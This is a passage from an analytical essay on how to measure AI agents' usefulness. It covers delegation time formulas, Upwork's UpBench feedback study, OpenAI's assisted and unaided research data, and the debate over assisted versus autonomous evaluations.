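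The formula also treats failed work as useless, although a person can often repair it. Let r be the number of minutes needed to turn a failed attempt into acceptable work. The expected time is then c + (1 − p) × r. For the same 120-minute task and 16% success rate, this gives:

| Time to repair a failure | Expected time if c = 30 | Expected time if c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | 80 minutes | 60 minutes |
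| 120 minutes (same as starting again) | 131 minutes | 111 minutes |
| 150 minutes | 156 minutes | 136 minutes |

An agent that never succeeds alone, and so has an automation rate of zero, can still save time. If c is 30 minutes and repairs take 60, each task takes 90 minutes instead of 120, or 25% less.

Someone might spend 150 minutes on a repair when starting again would take 120, because people don't know in advance how long a repair will take. This happened to the developer in METR's trial who lost at least an hour before deleting all the AI's changes.

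People can also choose which tasks to delegate, so an average success rate can be misleading. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Suppose both kinds of task take 120 minutes by hand and 30 minutes to prompt and check. Delegating a training-run check then takes 55 minutes on average, while delegating an inference task takes 120 and saves no time. A researcher who knows this will delegate only the checks. One who is over-optimistic about AI may delegate both, and will lose time on any inference task where the agent does worse than average.

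### Upwork's study: the same agents with and without feedback

Upwork announced that collaboration between people and agents raised project completion rates "by up to 70%" compared with agents alone. This relative gain matches the result for GPT-5 in *UpBench*, a paper by Upwork researchers, where the completion rate rose 14 percentage points, from 19.6% to 33.5%.

The researchers took 322 fixed-price jobs that clients had posted on Upwork and paid for. For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 criteria, such as "Must contain between 90-120 words", and labelled them by importance. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion labelled critical or important.

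Three agents attempted the jobs in the same simple scaffold, without web access. Freelancers marked each criterion as pass or fail and explained why. The agents then revised most of the failed jobs using these comments, and freelancers graded the new versions:

| Agent | First attempt | After one round of feedback | Relative gain | Share of retried failures that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
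| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 62.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 19.0% |

GPT-5 has the largest relative gain mainly because it started lowest. Claude repaired a larger share of its retried failures, but its relative gain is less than half of GPT-5's. The last column therefore better shows how well each agent used the feedback.

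Some of these repairs might have happened without feedback. An agent's work varies between attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't give the agents a second attempt without feedback. If a plain retry would have fixed 10% of GPT-5's failures, for example, feedback would account for only 9 of the 19 percentage points in the last column.

The freelancers' comments were also unusually helpful because they identified every criterion the work had failed. A client with only a vague sense that something is wrong can't give such precise feedback. But the agents had little software and couldn't look things up, so better-equipped agents might have used the same comments more effectively.

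The study had no group of freelancers who did the same jobs by hand, so it can't show whether people working with agents were faster than people alone. A round of feedback fixes 19% of GPT-5's failures. By the delegation formula, a round on a job that takes two hours by hand would therefore save time only if writing the comments and checking the new version took less than about 23 minutes.

The researchers offer a similar calculation in money. They value each approach at s × V − c, where s is its success rate, V is the value of a finished job, and c is its cost in dollars. Feedback is worth paying for when V is greater than the extra cost divided by the gain in success rate. For example, if feedback cost a hypothetical average of $10 per job, it would be worth paying for on jobs worth more than about $71 with GPT-5 (10 / 0.14) and about $87 with Claude. The researchers call their own version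 of the calculation illustrative.

Each extra round of feedback may help less than the last. Only Claude got a second round on a larger scale, and from its results the researchers estimated that it would complete at most 57% of jobs, however many rounds it got. But they fitted three unknowns to three data points, so almost any three results would have produced a good fit.

The jobs were also much easier than most freelance work. Upwork chose simple, well-defined projects on which agents had a reasonable chance of success, and 90% had budgets between $10 and $200. Jobs like these make up less than 6% of the value of services sold on the platform. Upwork also says that the criteria leave out tone and style, so a completed project may not be as good as a professional's. This helps explain why GPT-5 completed 19.6% of these jobs alone but only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Upwork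 has a commercial interest in showing that agents need people, but the low starting rates are in line with other tests.

### OpenAI's data on assisted and unaided research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026, some done with human help and some without. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

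A researcher's intervention doesn't always mean the agent needed help. The researcher might step in because the agent is stuck, but also because a shorter route has become obvious or the goal has changed. Suppose agents succeed on 80 out of 100 tasks, 44 of them with an intervention. They then succeed unaided on 36% of the tasks. If ten of the 44 would have succeeded anyway, the agents could have completed 46% alone. OpenAI's data can't show how often agents would have succeeded without the intervention.

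Other features of the data probably make the agents look better. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate and presumably kept back many that they thought an agent couldn't do. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably included a disproportionate share of the hard research questions.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam focuses on unaided results. By his reading of OpenAI's chart, agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, a far shorter length than benchmark scores suggest. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. Any unnecessary interventions would also widen the gap, because tasks that agents might have completed alone would count as assisted.

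Naam argues that an AI would have to complete many research tasks in sequence to improve itself without people, and that OpenAI's data suggest AI isn't close to doing this. A rough calculation supports him. If a project has ten 15-minute steps and an agent has an 86% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, it completes the project only 22% of the time.

The same agent can save time when a person checks and corrects its work. It fails an average of 1.4 of the ten steps. If the person spends three minutes checking each step and 15 minutes redoing each failed one, the project takes 51 minutes of the person's time instead of 150. So an agent that fails the project nearly four times out of five on its own can still cut the person's working time by about two thirds. Real projects are messier, since a mistake in one step may not become visible until several steps later, but unaided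 results like OpenAI's are clearly compatible with a large benefit to researchers.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. High-level planning still made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. Heavy use doesn't prove that the agents save time, as the developers who kept using Cursor showed. OpenAI says that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but its computing power has also grown.

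### Which is better evidence of capability?

One argument for assisted trials is that most people use AI this way. Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart of its own research, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none autonomously. Testing an agent alone removes help that a colleague would normally give, such as answering a question or warning that the plan is wrong. *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, a 2025 position paper by Haupt and Brynjolfsson that *UpBench* cites, therefore argues for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together.

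Anthropic may be the best example of AI providing a large benefit without working alone. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant. A test that counted only tasks AI completed without people would not have measured this benefit.

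In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure deserves much less weight than METR's estimate, because developers in the 2025 trial reported a gain when they had slowed down. It also covers only users of the newest model, so it may not match the pace of the company's progress over the year.

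An assisted trial is a poor way to compare AI models, however, because the result depends on the person as well as the model. It can also miss real progress. If delegating the earlier 120-minute task takes 30 minutes of prompting and checking, and failed work is useless, delegation saves time on average only when the model succeeds more than 25% of the time. Below that rate, a sensible person does the task by hand. A trial with such people would therefore show no change if a new model raised the success rate from 5% to 24%, an almost fivefold improvement.

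Autonomous tests would show that improvement. They also give every model the same tasks and don't require developers willing to work without AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) sees a more fundamental reason to care about independence. In *Import AI 455*, he writes that people delegate work when they trust both the skill and the independence of whoever does it. He notes that much of an AI researcher's work is jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. The longer an agent can work without supervision, the more of these jobs a researcher can hand over.

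The result of an autonomous test depends on the setup as well as the model, and a failed attempt may still save a professional hours of work. A high score, if graded honestly, is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can do the job than a low score is that the agent is useless. Slowdowns in assisted trials require similar caution, because they may reflect how fast the experts already work without the tools rather than a weakness in the tools.

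Confusing the two kinds of evidence can make people seem to disagree more than they do. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* presents Naam's argument and METR's report on Anthropic as opposite sides of a debate. But Naam's figures describe what agents do without people, while METR's describe how fast a company of people and agents improves. Agents could need frequent correction on tasks of a few hours and still account for most of Anthropic's acceleration. The two sides do disagree about what happens next, and METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

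A single experiment could measure both kinds of result on the same tasks. Researchers would randomly assign each task to a person working alone, a person with an agent, or an agent working alone. The same reviewers would then judge all the work without knowing who did it. That would show how often the agent succeeds and how much time it saves, including when its work needs repairs. METR came closest in 2025, when it ran a small test of an agent on issues from the developer trial.
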